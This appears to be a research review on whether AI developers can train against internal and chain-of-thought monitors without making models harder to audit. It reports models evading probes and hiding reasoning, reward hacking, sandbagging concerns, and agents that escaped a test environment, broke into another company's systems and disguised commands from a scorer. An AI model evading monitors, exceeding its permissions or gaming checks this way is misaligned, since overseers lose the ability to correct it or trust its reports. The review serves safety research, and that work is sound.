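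One check is to compare the model with a copy that has not read about monitoring. In the experiment on defects, the controls differed from the monitor-aware models only in what they had read, so the gap between 3.1% and 50.9% measures the effect of the documents. For a large commercial model, developers would have to filter documents about monitoring out of the training data and train a second copy, which would be expensive.

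This check can also mislead. A model that never read the documents would stay readable whether the documents prompted deliberate concealment in the model that did read them or only taught it to avoid a concept. Documents saying that nobody acts on the alarms would help here too.

If selection produced a habit of concealment, the habit should persist wherever something triggers it, even without a monitor. When researchers trained a small Qwen model against a monitor of its reasoning, the model also hacked undetected on tasks it had never trained on. So concealment that spreads to new settings is not enough to show that a model is planning it.

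Geodesic's toy model shows why training results can't replace this check. It includes aligned and misaligned patterns of thought that succeed equally often on the training task but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures of these patterns had indistinguishable performance during training. Only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned thinking produced good behavior outside the training task.

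The difficulty is making a model believe that nobody is watching. A model that suspects a test may behave as it would under observation, so good behaviour in an apparently private setting is only weak evidence of honesty. A rise in misbehaviour there is more informative, because we would not expect it from an honest model or from one with a fixed habit of evasion.

If both routes are at work, telling a model that its monitor is off could have different effects at different points in training. Early on, the model might hide only because it knows about the monitor, and the message would make it readable again. If training keeps rewarding the evasion, it may become a habit that no longer depends on that knowledge, and the message would have little effect on a later checkpoint. Researchers who tested only the finished model would see what looks like pure selection and miss that it began as deliberate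 concealment.

### What counts as hiding on purpose?

Researchers also need examples of deliberate concealment to learn whether a method can recognise it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have such examples. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something, so calling a case strategic deception requires claims about what the model believes and wants. Calling concealment deliberate requires similar claims, which people can dispute.

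Role-play makes a model's aims hard to establish. In one benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as a novelist might, so it may have been playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

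In another test, a user asked a question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help make a biological weapon, and demanded a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The benchmark's rules would count this as deception, but a model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to explain what it was doing.

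A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They did not see the same effect when they asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The researchers think the first prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

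Haskins and colleagues have a somewhat better case than most for saying that their models believed in a monitor, because they designed their documents to teach the models that one existed. But a model can believe in a monitor and still leave a topic out of its reasoning for some other reason.

Researchers often judge what a model intended by reading its chain of thought, and a stated plan to deceive usually settles whether to label the behaviour deceptive. But a model that deliberately conceals its reasoning may not state its plan, and this method would then label successful concealment as harmless. A detector that does well on those labels might still recognise only the deception that models write about.

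Smith and colleagues also consider detecting a broader category, statements that the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them could catch many strategic lies. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believed, and a model can conceal something from a monitor without saying anything false.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, takes a more permissive view. Its definition of deception does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs, and it argues that people can meaningfully identify deceptive behaviour even if the systems have no beliefs or goals in the strict sense. It adds that under functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and goals if its functional capabilities are complex enough, and that consciousness is probably not necessary for either.

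The two positions serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone deciding whether a model's answers mislead customers can study its behaviour without asking what it believes. The question of belief does matter when testing a detector meant for strategic deception, because a reflex and a plan may look quite different inside the network. Smith and colleagues warn that even a detector that always recognises strategic deception might not respond to reflexes. A test set of mostly reflexes labelled "deceptive" could make that detector look useless and one that recognises only reflexes look reliable.

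## Should readings of internals be used in training?

Developers can use an internal monitor to check a finished model, or they can feed the monitor's readings back into training. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training on the readings makes the monitor useless for checking the model.

### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Both effects lower the detector's readings, so developers can't tell from the readings which one they got.

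Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this warning into a rule that developers may train on a model's output, but never on what their tools reveal about how the model produced it. Developers use those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on the findings teaches the model to evade detection. The rule covers written reasoning as well as activations, and it also covers indirect uses, such as repairing a flawed training task because a monitor exposed the flaw. Mowshowitz expects companies to be tempted to break the rule, because penalising whatever a monitor finds makes a model look better immediately, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people.

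*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, retells a numerical example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. If developers train against the test, almost every model will pass, so the chance that a model that passes is aligned stays at 10%.

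Now suppose developers leave the test out of training, discard any model that fails and try another method. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Discarding models is also selection, but a much weaker kind, because it doesn't push any model towards the changes that fool the test. It is expensive, though, because only 18 models in 100 pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

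### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda defended research on training with internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). He does not know whether companies should use such methods on their leading models, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

Nanda's main argument is that all training relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what developers want. A grader who rewards honest-looking answers may get answers that only look honest, yet most researchers accept training on outputs. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this but forbid training on internals. Researchers need experiments to find out which proxies fail and how badly.

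Readings of internals might also let developers specify things they can't specify through behaviour alone. Suppose two models give the same honest answer, one because it is honest and the other only because it represents the situation as a test. A grader who sees only the answers has to reward both equally, but an internal monitor might distinguish them.

The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to one critic, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who also opposes training on outputs. He argues that it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves the problems that are hardest to see. He would prefer to understand networks well enough to write a goal into them directly. The April post describes this as intractable and says that such a goal would probably not survive further training.

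Nanda considers some uses of internals in training riskier than others. He worries more about refitting a probe during training than about using a frozen one. He would worry little about using internals to make a model write tidier code, but he worries more about using them against reward hacking, because that might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

He also distinguishes between fighting gradient descent, when a model can score well only by misbehaving, and steering it towards an honest solution that is already available. According to the April post, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a similar idea on written reasoning. Before training, they classified the reward for the reasoning as aligned with the reward for the output, in conflict with it, or unrelated to it. Only conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor. By this standard, the rewards in Cundy and Gleave's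 lie-detector experiment conflicted. Nobody has shown that the classification predicts what happens to activations.

### The last place left to check

In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen rejects the comparison between outputs and internals. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning behind it, and if they train on the reasoning, they can check the activations. After they train on activations, they have nothing deeper to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears, the obvious explanation is that the internals have become harder to read.

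Companies have already put some pressure on written reasoning, partly by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a grader used in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how even this little exposure could matter. If the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of its attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only for those, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million. The model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Its reasoning would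 otherwise be unchanged, so a general measure of monitorability would not reveal the loss. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario was unlikely.

Schoen also objects that companies tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone shows that it makes models harder to monitor. Schoen thinks those who want to use the method should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda replies that the research would be easy to do, even if the company selling a method never did it. But he thinks critics would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose or breaks a tool that matters, and in February he thought internals had proved important only for detecting misuse. That point is weaker now. Anthropic's later system cards describe using activations to find fabricated results and unspoken awareness of graders, so developers have more to lose if a method breaks these tools.

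Nanda's other answer is that there are many tools for reading internals, and they need not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or models that describe activations in words may still work. A probe for one concept may also keep working after a model is trained against a probe for another.

How much this helps depends on how closely the tools' failures are linked. With a second, equally accurate test in MacDermott's example and no training against either, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned if the tests err independently. If they err on exactly the same models, the chance stays at 50%. Training against the first test makes a pass on it uninformative, but a pass on the second can still raise the chance from 10% to 50%, provided that the training hasn't made that test unreliable too.

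The research group Aether looked for this kind of damage in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that were easy to cheat on, penalised it using one monitor at a time, and measured how the other monitors' performance changed. Some monitors were probes, and others were language models that read the text. Training against a probe made all the text monitors worse at telling cheating from honest work. Training against weak text monitors also seemed to make the probes worse, while training against a strong one improved most of the other monitors.

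In one run, the penalty came from a weak text monitor, and the AUC of a stronger monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.81. The stronger monitor still scored cheating high, but it had begun to score honest answers high too. More often, held-out monitors scored cheating lower but could still rank it above honest work, so developers could have recovered some accuracy by resetting the alarm threshold.

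These results come from one small model in one environment, with wide margins of error. The team applied its probes to the original model's activations, so the damage came entirely from changes in the text. It advises developers who rely on a held-out monitor to have evidence, or at least a theoretical reason, to expect that training won't degrade it. Checking the monitor several times during training would reveal damage earlier, but if developers keep adjusting the training in response, the monitor is no longer held out.

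### Goodfire's plans

Much of the argument in 2026 has been about the interpretability company Goodfire. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example.

Suppose developers train a model on text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break the update into labelled parts. For each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, it calculates the average over all tokens of

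a × (f·g),

where a is how active the entry is at that token, f is the entry's direction and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Entries with large values show what the example would change. Developers could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. Goodfire acknowledges that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. It says that other algorithms can do this, but that its current techniques work only for relatively simple behaviours.

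Critics reply that choosing among the parts is safe only if developers can identify and correctly interpret all of them, since any selection pressure would otherwise shift to the parts they don't understand. Goodfire partly agrees, acknowledging in its essay that current tools miss some of the structure in activations and that the meaning of a network's components can drift during training.

The company's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), was simpler. It used probes to reward a model for reducing hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, the model could then correct or retract them, and other probes graded the result. To compute the reward, the researchers ran the model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes there, so the trained model could not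 increase its reward by changing how it encoded a claim.

With probes running alongside it to help, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The probes also still worked on the trained model's own activations. Scoring text with a frozen copy of the original model can't fully explain this success, because Cundy and Gleave did the same and some of their models learned to evade the detector. A more likely reason is that honesty was easy to learn here, since a model can state what it knows and admit ignorance about the rest.

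Goodfire calls the conflict with auditing "a real tension" and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools must use little compute, while the testing tools can be slow and thorough because developers need them only before deployment. Goodfire accepts that tools built on the same assumptions may share weaknesses. It says all such solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

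Some critics worry more about who will buy the research than about the research itself. One commenter on Nanda's post could not see how Goodfire's investors would earn the more than $1.2 billion in future profits they seemed to expect unless the company helped leading laboratories train their models. Nanda thought this would be a poor business plan, because there are only about five such customers and he doubted that any would pay more than $25 million for methods it could rediscover itself. He was also fairly sure, from talking to Goodfire, that this was not its main plan.

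Goodfire's *Large Language Models* says that the company works with "companies training foundation models" to interpret their models. These could include leading laboratories, but it doesn't say that they train on the readings. In July, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and showed it reproducing the hallucination method. Outside customers may soon be able to train on probes without building the software themselves. Nanda had expected the engineering work to keep such methods out of frontier training for some time, but a commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most.

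Goodfire also uses probes without any reward. In *Probe-based data attribution*, it used a probe to find the training examples that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests it previously refused. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Mowshowitz's rule would forbid this too, since the probe's findings affect a later model, but the pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a penalty on every answer.

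### How much does reward-only training protect?

The announcement of Silico revived the accusation that Goodfire was using the forbidden technique. Rauno Arike of Aether responded with *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, which reviews experiments on training with probes. Arike argues that no proxy is off limits in itself, but that developers must keep some measures for validation that are unrelated to those they train on.

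The review relies heavily on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues used a deception probe's score as part of the reward. The models could pass programming tasks by writing the expected answers into the code, and some learned to cheat in text that the probe did not flag. But when the KL and probe penalties were both strong enough, all four models learned to solve the tasks honestly and passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat.

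Taufeeque and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, could make deception probes less accurate. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. During the same training, the share of answers that called the cheating acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, so the models may have stopped representing it as deceptive. A new probe fitted on the task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding the probe penalty did not make the shift larger.

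An experiment by Gupta and Jenner was less encouraging. They rewarded a model for producing harmful text that a probe missed, so it could score well only by evading the probe. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so training had changed the activations themselves. This fits Nanda's view that the danger is greatest when training fights gradient descent.

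*No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that the favourable results come from training runs that were too short. Even if only 1 answer in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses, a long enough run should find these lies, according to the post, because reinforcement learning is good at finding rare answers that score well.

A commenter replies that the post confuses a model's answers with its internals. If developers doubled every activation that one part of a network passes on and halved the weights that read those activations, the outputs would stay the same. Rewarding particular answers doesn't favour either version of the network, though it still favours any lies the probe misses.

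The April post is more permissive than Arike. It favours training on several kinds of monitor, because a model may find honesty easier than fooling all of them at once. In one experiment it cites, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code. The model could use its reasoning to get past a monitor of its outputs or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both together. The post's author would prefer to keep some monitors out of training, but thinks that training on all of them might be acceptable if they are varied enough.

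One commenter objects that without a held-out monitor, nobody could tell whether the plan had worked. The author replies that parents don't usually leave part of a child's upbringing undone to test whether the rest succeeded. The analogy is weak here because parents don't face the problem that each correction may make the next fault harder to see.

### Which arguments concern selection only?

Almost all of these arguments are about selection for opacity. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* explicitly compares the danger to natural selection. It proposes running evaluations on an older version of the model, from before developers used the tools in training. Frozen copies, separate tools for testing and held-out monitors all address the same selection pressure.

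The case against training on internals also depends on a monitor staying reliable if developers keep it out of training, but a model that hides its intentions deliberately could make the monitor unreliable anyway. When OpenAI published its results on penalising written reasoning, Evan Hubinger agreed that it was probably better not to train on reasoning, but worried that people saw this as a complete solution. He argued that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that highly advanced models may eventually learn to hide their intentions deliberately. Mowshowitz agrees, and advises developers to assume that a capable enough model will not trust its reasoning to be private.

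In 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what would happen if a model knew about a monitor that was not used in its training. Haskins and colleagues have since shown that this knowledge can greatly increase undetected deception in written reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues tested models on activation monitors and found that the models could not lower their scores when asked to. It is therefore safer to assume that a monitor kept out of training stays reliable if it reads activations rather than written reasoning, at least for now.

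If future models can hide their activations at will, keeping a monitor out of training will protect it less than Mowshowitz's rule suggests. That would strengthen the case for training on internals early, to shape a model's motives before it can hide them. But if this failed, the model would still have a reason to hide, and developers would have trained it against one of the monitors they need to detect the failure.

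## Which safeguards address which threat?

Keeping a monitor out of training removes the selection pressure to evade it, but a model that knows about the monitor might still hide from it on purpose. Keeping the monitor secret prevents deliberate hiding as long as the model doesn't suspect it exists, but if the monitor's score enters the reward, training can still select for unreadable internals. Most other safeguards also work much better against one threat than the other.

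| Safeguard | Selection for opacity | Deliberate concealment | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitors out of training | Strong: removes the direct pressure | Weak: the model may infer the monitor or read about it | Good for written reasoning, thinner for activations | Developers lose a way to correct misbehaviour |
| Remove the reward for misbehaviour | Strong where developers find the flaw | Weak: a model with longer-term aims still has a reason to hide | A mathematical model and simulations | Finding and repairing flawed tasks |
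| Train against a monitor only with a high TPR, limited exploration and a strong KL penalty | Partial: limits the search for evasion | Weak: the model can search for itself | Experiments on small models | Some loss of capability |
| Refit and compare monitors after training | Partial: reveals opacity but doesn't prevent it | Partial: the model may adapt to the new monitor | Experiments on small models | Fresh labels and behavioural tests |
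| Limit what training data says about monitors | None if the monitor's score enters the reward | Partial: the model may learn about monitors later | Indirect, mostly from biology | Filtering, and less help with safety research |
| Measure activation control in each new model | None: selection doesn't require it | A warning only | Tests of open models | Low |
| Be cautious about training models to introspect | None | Partial: control also grows without such training | Mostly argument | Less reliable self-reports |
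| Look for deceptive aims early | Weak: a habit needs no aim | Strong if deception develops gradually | Mostly argument | Monitoring throughout training |
| Use several different monitors | Partial: depends on shared failures | Partial: depends on shared failures | Mixed | More compute and more alarms to review |

### Keeping monitors out of the reward

When OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag an answer, OpenAI leaves the answer's reward unchanged and keeps the answer in the training data, as Hochberg notes in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026). Training therefore continues to reward known misbehaviour, but lowering the rewards or deleting the answers would favour misbehaviour that the monitors miss.

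OpenAI has a similar policy for written reasoning, and kept it after graders accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause one. A reviewer at Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models not to mention worrying aims, such as seeking power.

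Developers who keep a monitor out of the reward need another way to reduce misbehaviour. One option is to repair the task that rewarded it. Hochberg compares this with a penalty in a mathematical model of an agent that faces some impossible tasks. Completing a task earns 1, cheating costs k, and concealing the cheating costs a further c. The penalty withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches the agent. If the monitor catches a share d of concealed cheating, such cheating earns

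1 − d − c − k

on average. Giving up on an impossible task earns 0, so the penalty deters concealed cheating there only if d is greater than 1 − c − k. With c and k both at 0.05, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. A high TPR on open cheating would not be enough.

If developers score the work with tests that the agent never sees, cheating earns nothing. Concealed cheating then earns −0.1 whether or not the monitor catches it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Hochberg also considers rewarding the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In simulations of a single network, when this reward was introduced at the same time as the penalty, reports often failed to replace concealed cheating by the end of training. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs.

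Developers can repair only the flaws they find in training tasks, and these repairs don't remove every motive for deliberate concealment. Even if every training task were sound, a model trying to reach deployment with its aims intact would still have a reason to hide them.

### Training against a monitor more safely

Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who train with a lie detector use one with a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data, an off-policy method that limits exploration, and a strong KL penalty towards a model they trust to be honest. They also recommend a held-out monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

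Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas* gives some support for strong probe penalties. The models in these runs could pass a visible coding test without solving the problem. In 72% of runs without a probe penalty, the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all the tests by more than 30 percentage points, the original study's threshold for deception. That share fell to 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty increased. Honest solutions were available in these tasks, so the result may not carry over to tasks where only cheating earns the reward.

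None of these settings stops a model from searching for a way to hide while it processes an input. A KL penalty could even preserve concealment if the reference model already hides that it deceives people.

### Comparing monitors after training

A held-out monitor can reveal whether a fall in alarms is real. Hochberg proposes a "divergence test", which compares the share of answers flagged by the training monitor with the share flagged by an independent one. If both are equally good at catching open cheating and neither raises false alarms, the expected difference is

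(d′ − d)κ,

where d and d′ are the shares of concealed cheating that the training monitor and the independent monitor catch, and κ is the share of answers that contain it. Suppose 20% of answers contain concealed cheating, and the monitors catch 10% and 60% of it. They flag 2% and 12% of answers, a difference of 10 percentage points.

If the two monitors miss the same cases, the difference between them is zero even though the cheating continues. This can happen even if the independent monitor is never used in training. The models that Gupta and Jenner trained against one probe also evaded some other probes, including probes of different types. The monitors can also diverge when nothing is wrong, because their false positive rates differ.

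Another check is to run the model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the same probe there. In Hochberg's reanalysis, 119 of the 266 runs had low probe scores on the trained model's own activations, and 67 of those also had low scores on the frozen copy's activations. The second check exposed many misleading scores, but 33 of the 67 runs that passed both checks still failed the behavioural standard, with a gap of more than 10 percentage points between visible and full test results.

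These comparisons can also expose deliberate concealment if the model hasn't prepared for both monitors. A model that recognises the comparison as a test could behave well until the test ends, so Hochberg recommends independent monitoring after release as well.

### Limiting what models learn about monitors

A deceptive model would need to know that it is an AI in training, how training works, what its overseers look for, and roughly how any tools that read its thoughts operate. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes withholding much of this information. It estimates that removing two alignment forums and a large archive of machine learning papers would cut about 80% of the relevant text.

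The best evidence that filtering works comes from another subject, potentially dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on this subject from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, contrasts this with methods that try to make a finished model forget, which may suppress a behaviour but leave the knowledge intact. The review also describes a newer filtering method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which does less damage to useful abilities and works better as models get larger.

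Filtering a full training set takes a lot of compute. When Anthropic filtered information about weapons of mass destruction out of its training data, its most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on the full set. The company instead used a much smaller one that was almost as accurate.

Knowledge of monitors may be harder to keep from a model than knowledge of biology. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and an agent with web access could look up research on monitors. Agents can also try to work out how people are checking them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hochberg, they read the test's paper and code to find out how it scored them. They wrongly concluded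 that the scorer would inspect their transcripts, and disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors read. Keeping the real monitors secret would not have prevented the attempt, because the agents were trying to hide from a check that did not exist.

Keeping a model from gaining situational awareness at all is a more ambitious goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on what causes situational awareness, and whether developers can prevent it, as still in its early stages.

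Filtering has drawbacks besides the compute it requires. Models that have never read alignment research would be less useful for doing it. The 2023 post suggests training a filtered model first, checking that it is safe, and only then teaching it alignment research, while still withholding the most sensitive details, such as exact test procedures. Some researchers also expect that a model with no background knowledge of reward hacking would be more likely to become misaligned if flawed training rewarded it for hacking, because it would be less able to recognise and correct the behaviour.

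The benefit of secrecy depends on what the model could do with the information. Haskins and colleagues found that their models hid their written reasoning after reading about a monitor, and they recommend keeping documents about monitors out of training data. But Baldelli and colleagues found that explaining an activation score to models rarely helped them change it. For now, secrecy probably does more to protect monitors of written reasoning than monitors of activations. That could change if models get better at controlling their activations.

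### Secrecy or openness?

Researchers disagree about whether to withhold information from models. Some want to keep as many auditing tools as possible in reserve for the most dangerous systems. Others assume that a model will eventually learn everything its developers know and would rather be honest with it from the start.

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to check a monitor. Outside researchers can't find flaws in a tool they can't study, but if they publish the flaws they do find, their papers may end up in a later model's training data. Hochberg would have companies report failures and fixes to an independent body, leaving out details a model could use to evade monitors. Computer security researchers similarly report a flaw privately and usually publish it only once a fix is available. The comparison is imperfect because a software fix can close a flaw for good, whereas a monitor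 may need to stay partly secret for as long as developers rely on it.

Developers can be honest with a model without telling it everything. They could tell it that monitors read its activations without disclosing which layers the monitors read or where the alarm thresholds are. Under this approach, they could still publish a monitor's general design and error rates, but they couldn't remove all discussion of monitors from the training data.

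Lying to a model is riskier. The 2023 post suggests that, if necessary, developers could train on plausible but subtly wrong texts about alignment to mislead a misaligned AI. If the model found out, it would have less reason to believe anything else they said. That would also weaken the test in which researchers tell a model that its monitor is off, because the test works only if the model believes them.

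### Tracking activation control

Kowalski and colleagues recommend testing every new generation of models for activation control, as developers already do for dangerous capabilities. If a model could time this control precisely or direct it at a chosen layer, they would take that as a sign that current monitors were no longer adequate for it. They also advise against training models to score lower on their benchmark, because this might hide the ability instead of removing it. In that case, a safeguard against deliberate concealment would have created selection pressure toward unreadable internals.

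The results could also help developers design better monitors. Control was strongest in the deeper half of the network, so probes that read earlier layers might be harder to influence. But abstract concepts such as deception may not be easy to read in those layers.

A low score on a test of activation control would not prove that a model can't conceal its internals, because the model might underperform on purpose or the test might miss the relevant skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found a similar problem in the situational awareness tests that Google DeepMind used to argue that a model could not scheme against its developers. Most of the tasks concerned the system's configuration, and tests confined to one session would miss awareness that builds up across sessions or in stored memory. Selection pressure could also make internals unreadable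 even if the model can't control its activations.

Training models to report their internal states accurately could make them easier to audit, but it could also help them tell whether an attempt to hide was working. Kowalski and colleagues raise this risk but did not measure it. Developers could test for it by measuring how well a model controls its activations before and after such training. Avoiding introspection training would not prevent this control entirely, since the Olmo models gained it during ordinary training.

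### Finding deceptive aims early

Evan Hubinger argues that monitoring tools only have to work on the models that arise during training, because developers choose how they train a model. He thinks developers would fail if they had to judge whether an arbitrary model was deceptive. Before a model can become deceptively aligned, it must develop goals that extend beyond the current episode. If monitors detect that change, developers can intervene before the model tries to deceive them.

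The argument depends on deception developing slowly enough to notice. Suppose developers check a model every 1,000 training steps, and each check has a 70% chance of detecting the early signs. If the model takes 5,000 steps to go from the first signs to competent hiding, the developers get five checks, and the probability of detection is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. If it takes 200 steps, the chance that a check falls in that period is 20%, and the probability of detection drops to 14%. The 99.8% figure assumes that the checks fail independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same probe.

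Nobody knows which case is more realistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that in nearly all demonstrations linking changes in a network's internals to later changes in behaviour, researchers knew what had happened and looked back for its origins. That is much easier than recognising a warning sign in advance. Deliberate concealment might also begin after training, when a deployed model first reads about its monitor, and checks during training would miss that.

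Critics of Hubinger's argument are less pessimistic about finished models. One thinks a checker trained directly to recognise deception could work unless the model were much smarter than the checker. But training one would require examples that resemble real deceptive models, and researchers have few of those.

If developers penalise an early sign of a deceptive aim, they train the model against the monitor that found it. Discarding the model, or returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the training, puts much less pressure on the monitor. Early detection offers little protection against selection, because training can select a habit that defeats a monitor even when the model has no deceptive aim to detect.

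### Using several monitors

Several monitors can protect against both threats if they fail in different cases. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated, in which case ten techniques are no safer than one.

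Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of using several monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of deceptive answers independently, so all three miss 1 in 1,000. If 2% of deceptive answers get past every monitor of this kind, the combined miss rate rises to about 2.1%, and adding more monitors of the same kind cannot bring it below 2%.

Under selection, combining monitors matters most when they affect the reward. In the example where a monitor had to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating, one that catches 70% would fail. Two such monitors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, which is just enough, but only 70% if they missed the same cases. Training would also favour cheating that both miss, so their misses could become more correlated. Developers therefore need at least one monitor that does not affect the reward, even if they train against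 several others.

Deliberate concealment can defeat several monitors at once when they all depend on the same representation. Kowalski and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor that work in very different ways, and all of them usually missed a concept that the model was trying not to think about. This was partly because the activations contained little about the concept, but four monitors that read the same activations still aren't four independent sources of evidence. More broadly, Dung and Mai argue that if deceptive alignment emerges early in training, it could undermine most of the techniques they review, including methods that read or change a model's representations.

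Monitors may also become more alike as they improve, as *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found, which would make combining them less useful.

Monitors are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. Hochberg suggests giving the written reasoning to one monitor, the code edits to another and the results of hidden tests to a third. A probe would add evidence from activations. The monitors should also differ from the model they oversee, since a monitor built from that model may not classify the model's misbehaviour as wrong. If developers fit every probe on the same labelled examples of deception, all of the probes could miss kinds of deception that those examples don't include, whether or not the model deliberately conceals them.
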